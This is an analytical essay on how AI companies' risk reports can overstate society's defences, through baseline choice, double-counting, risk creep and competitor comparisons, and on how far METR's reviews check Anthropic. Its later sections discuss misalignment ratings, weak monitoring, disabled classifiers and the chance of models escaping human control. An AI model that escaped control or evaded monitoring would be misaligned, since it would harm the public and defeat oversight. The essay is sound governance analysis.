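A company could count a planned defence as though it already worked. Anthropic's risk reports may describe safeguards that the company has in place or plans "to implement shortly". Anthropic's policy requires it to keep to that description or report any changes, usually in a later report. The company has some control over when its own safeguards arrive, but it has no such control over other people's plans. For example, an assessor might have counted on a rule that American DNA suppliers screen 50-nucleotide orders from October 2026, but the rule never took effect in that form.

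In one documented case, a company counted a protection that was switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Ana Maria Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap lasted 11 months and led Anthropic to revise its February verdict. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

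This was a mistake that Anthropic reported itself, and it concerned a safeguard rather than societal adaptation, so it is not an example of gaming. But Anthropic took months to discover that those classifiers were off, even though it runs them, and it knows far less about whether a hospital has installed a patch.

A company could also describe the best-protected users as if they were typical, though this is not a documented practice. Suppose a fifth of organisations install patches quickly and attacks on them succeed 1% of the time, while attacks on everyone else succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 8.2%. A report that discussed only the well-defended organisations would be accurate about them but understate the average risk about eightfold. Such a report might cite the Firefox repairs and omit that 12% of reported open-source flaws have patches.

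Crediting one defence to several releases is harder to spot because it can be legitimate. If every report compares the present with 2023, each one should include any defence that society has built since then. With a rolling baseline, a defence should count only once. After the first report, the baseline already includes its effect, so counting it again subtracts harm that it has already prevented. Counting a defence in three such reports would make a 10% cut in risk look like a 27% cut. Nobody has documented a developer doing this either, but it is difficult to rule out when a framework doesn't specify a baseline.

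The fourth method is to choose the comparison date after seeing the result. In the invented laboratory example, the new model added 50 successes per thousand compared with a world without AI, and 2 compared with a competitor's model. A company that had run both comparisons could publish the smaller figure and argue convincingly that it was the relevant one. Chen and Alaga found that developers' policies did not consistently state a baseline, which makes this possible, but they did not show that anyone had done it.

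Companies change their comparisons, sometimes shortly before a report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy revised the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, including AI research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Anthropic said the threshold would not be crossed if progress was steady, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

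Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year on some scale, and without AI tools would now have fallen to 5 because the easy improvements had run out. AI tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the rate compared with a world without them, but a comparison with the past shows no change. Anthropic prefers the comparison with the past because the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate is more likely to stay steady.

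That is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic published both the change and the reason for it. But the revision came only a week before July 15, the date as of which its August report assessed its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. When a model is that close to a threshold, the choice of comparison can determine whether it counts as having crossed.

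### How small additions accumulate

Suppose each of ten releases would raise total risk by 15% if nobody improved their defences. The company says that society's adaptation cuts the risk by 10% each time. The risk after ten releases, compared with the start, is then:

total = (1.15 × 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.41

Each release seems to add 3.5%, and the ten together add 41%. Now suppose that defences really cut risk by only 3% each time. The total becomes:

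total = (1.15 × 0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 2.98

Risk has almost tripled. These are the totals for several possible cuts:

| Cut from better defences, per release | Change in risk, per release | Total after ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | +15% | 4.05 |
| 3% | +11.6% | 2.98 |
| 10% | +3.5% | 1.41 |
| 13% | almost none | about 1.0 |

After one release, the true risk is about 8% higher than the reported risk, a difference that no current method could reliably detect. After ten releases, it is more than double. If the company had a rule against releasing any model that added more than 5% to the risk, all ten models would pass on the reported figures even though each one actually exceeded the limit.

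Risk would be even higher if the ten reported cuts were really one defence counted ten times. With only one 10% cut against ten increases, it would reach 3.64 times the starting level.

Total risk can also grow even when every figure is accurate. If defences really do cut risk by 10% each time, risk still rises 41% after ten releases and roughly doubles after twenty. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this risk creep. Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic because a gradual rise may go unnoticed. Chen and Alaga and the Berkeley-led *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also warned of accumulation.

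If six companies each released a new model every six months, ten models would come out in under a year. No company would have released more than two of them, and each could truthfully say that it had added very little.

The example simplifies in ways that could exaggerate the growth. A new model often replaces an old one, and ten similar models may be little more dangerous than the best of them. Some estimates of defences could also be too high and others too low, so that the errors partly cancel out. That is less likely if the same company makes all the estimates and benefits when they are too high.

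### When matching a weaker competitor adds no risk

Companies that compare themselves with competitors usually argue that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined what would have to be true for this argument to hold.

A company that points to a competitor's model to justify relaxing its own safeguards must establish that the model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully raise the total risk. All three are difficult. Developers struggle to measure even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 while still unsure whether the model needed them. Competitors may exaggerate what their models can do, and they may keep their safeguards secret. Both would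 make a competitor's model look more dangerous than it is, and so make relaxing the company's own safeguards look harmless.

Even with perfect information, total misuse risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three:

- Attackers know about the competitor's risky model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

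Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Forty know about a competitor's poorly protected model, and 10% of them succeed. The other 60 use a better-known model with strong safeguards, and 1% of them succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 4.6. If the better-known company lowers its safeguards to match its competitor's, 10% of its 60 users will succeed, and the expected number will more than double to 10, even though the company's safeguards are no weaker than its competitor's.

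If all 100 attackers already knew about the weaker model and could use it just as easily, they would already have succeeded 10% of the time, and matching that model would have changed nothing. The argument therefore depends on facts about attackers that a developer rarely knows.

It is weaker still for accidents, which become more common with more users, and for loss of control. Williams and colleagues consider two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control. Having both roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

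Courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that its failure made no difference because the worker would have become ill anyway. Some legal systems hold every operator liable, rejecting the test of what would have happened without a single company's contribution. Meta's threshold is based on the same test.

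OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the weaker developer prevents it from becoming the worst but does not set a minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 81%. If the rival then fell to 60%, OpenAI could go down to 61% and still keep its promise. The only other limit would be that OpenAI must judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

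### Problems with a fixed baseline

Supporters of rolling baselines can reply that a fixed baseline can be manipulated too, because somebody has to choose the year. Suppose there were 40 serious attacks in 2021, 25 in 2023 and 38 this year. Attacks have then fallen by 5% since 2021 but risen by 52% since 2023. A company that wanted to look safe would choose 2021 as the baseline, and a campaigner who wanted to restrict AI would choose 2023.

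A fixed baseline can also exaggerate the danger if the assessor leaves out defences that people have built since. A company selling closed models might use this to make a rival's open-weight model look more dangerous than it is.

The more practical complaint is that a fixed baseline may require safeguards that no longer reduce risk. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a determined attacker who is refused will go elsewhere, but an honest user may be left without help, as happened to Hugging Face's response team. The Frontier Model Forum also doubts that a developer could keep to a static standard for long unless the rest of the industry adopted it.

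These are good reasons not to rely on a 2023 comparison alone when choosing safeguards, but weaker reasons to stop reporting it. A badly chosen year gives every report the same flawed starting figure, so readers can still see whether risk is rising from one report to the next, and they can object to the year once they know it. A rolling baseline requires a new comparison and new estimates of what has changed in each report, and errors in these can compound, as they did over the ten releases.

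### Limiting the total

The simplest remedy is to report the result against both kinds of baseline. A reader who saw both the 50 and the 2 from the laboratory example would know that the model was dangerous and that withholding only that model might achieve little. Publishing both figures would also remove much of the benefit of choosing a baseline late. However, this approach requires a control group without AI, and such groups are becoming harder to find and less typical of ordinary users. It also does not correct exaggerated claims about society's defences, which could distort both figures.

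An assessor can also hold attackers' access to AI fixed while updating defences, as Anthropic did in its 2023 policy when it refused to let other companies' language models lower its safety levels. Better patching or DNA screening would then reduce the estimate, but a competitor's careless release would not. Over the ten releases, each report would show the total increase since the start instead of another 3.5%. By the tenth, even a company using its own favourable figures would have to report an increase of 41%.

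This would still miss the difference between 41% and the true increase of 198%. It would also be a poor guide for deciding whether to withhold one more model when attackers already have several like it, so a company might reasonably report a comparison with competitors' models alongside it.

A ceiling on absolute risk would stop accumulation more directly. If a regulator capped total risk at 1.5 times its starting level, a true increase of 11.6% per release would break the limit at the fourth release. But a company that reported increases of 3.5% would appear to stay below it for all ten releases, so a ceiling depends on accurate measurement. AI developers also lack the long failure records that make such limits workable in aviation and nuclear power.

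A ceiling on risk to society has to cover all developers together. If the limit allows a 50% increase and six companies each assume they may use all of it, together they could add up to 300%. A regulator could divide the allowance among them or require them to reduce existing risk before adding more, but a single company can't do either.

Anthropic, for example, says its earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that total risk also depends on what other developers do. It still promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to say when it considers that risk significant, even if its marginal contribution is small.

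Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts how the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the change for abandoning commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

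A European transport rule known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. It also uses a rolling baseline, but it is stricter than the AI companies' clauses.

Transport operators must compare a new system with the best current practice, while an AI company may compare its system with that of a competitor with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

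A new train also usually replaces an old one. If ten generations of trains are each at least as safe as the last, the tenth is at least as safe as the first. But AI models often add to what attackers already have, especially when people can keep old open-weight models. Ten models can therefore leave society much worse off even if each adds only a little compared with the existing risk.

A GAMAB rule for AI would give the same protection only if a regulator applied it to total risk after each release, not just to the new model. In the ten-release example, defences would then have to cut risk by at least 13% each time to offset the 15% increase. If defenders fell short, the release would have to wait or come with stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a milder version, in which developers promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level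 and to share enough information for others to judge. That would work well only while the industry's standards stayed high.

### Checking whether defences exist

Every method that gives credit for adaptation needs evidence that the defences are working. Some kinds of evidence are much easier to exaggerate than others:

| Defence | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Number of flaws found or patches released | Share of exposed computers running the patch |
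| DNA screening | A supplier's statement that it screens | Whether the supplier refuses disguised test orders |
| Payment checks | A written company procedure | Whether staff stop unannounced fake requests |

For example, in the test with fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, an assessor who relied on membership of the DNA suppliers' industry group would have given credit for a defence that failed in 12 of 13 cases.

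A sensible rule would count a defence only once someone outside the company has confirmed it, only for the users they examined, and only while it keeps working. In the ten-release example, if an outside check had found a 3% cut after the first release, that figure would have replaced the claimed 10% before the error could grow. The rule would sometimes be too strict, since some defences work before anyone has measured them. But a company that wanted credit sooner would have a reason to pay for the measurements.

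Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside checks can achieve much yet. Writing about loss of control, she argues that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Claims about adaptation often have the same fault. The claim that "defences have improved" is too vague to verify, whereas an auditor could test the claim that 80% of hospitals in a country install critical patches within 14 days.

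Board approval adds a different kind of protection, because Anthropic's directors and trustees can ask why the company chose a particular comparison, and their names are attached to the answer. But the special procedure applies when industry-wide risk is high and a marginal argument plays a major role, and the company decides whether those conditions are met. The board also works mainly from the company's analysis, so it may notice a weak argument but probably won't discover that a supplier ships dangerous orders.

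Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need. The Trust can request one in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and be free to publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

### What METR's reviews found

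METR has reviewed parts of both risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026. The first report, from February, argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version that anticipated changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, so outside review can improve a report as well as criticise it.

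Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

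The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating will stay accurate. Good safeguards that keep the risk low may also work for the next model, but a rating that is low because current models aren't capable enough could become wrong with the next release. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell which reason applies.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Claims about society's defences could mislead in the same way, because the published examples may be accurate and still give too favourable an impression.

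METR described its review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made some minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments and changed none of its conclusions.

METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that Anthropic also provided equipment and office space and cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses.

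Better access for reviewers did not give the public access to the same evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence they cannot see.

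Some people do not think METR is independent enough for that. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties would probably disqualify an auditor. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

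These objections are strongest against treating METR's agreement as proof that a model is safe. They matter less when METR criticises Anthropic, since its social ties and its reliance on the company for access would both give it reasons to be gentle. METR's finding that the February report did not support its own conclusion is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem.

METR's reviews covered misalignment and automated research, where society's defences make little difference, so they did not test a claim about adaptation. Testing one would require a different kind of access. A reviewer inside Anthropic can find out whether a classifier was running, but hospitals hold the records that show whether they have installed a patch, and DNA suppliers hold those that show whether they refuse dangerous orders.
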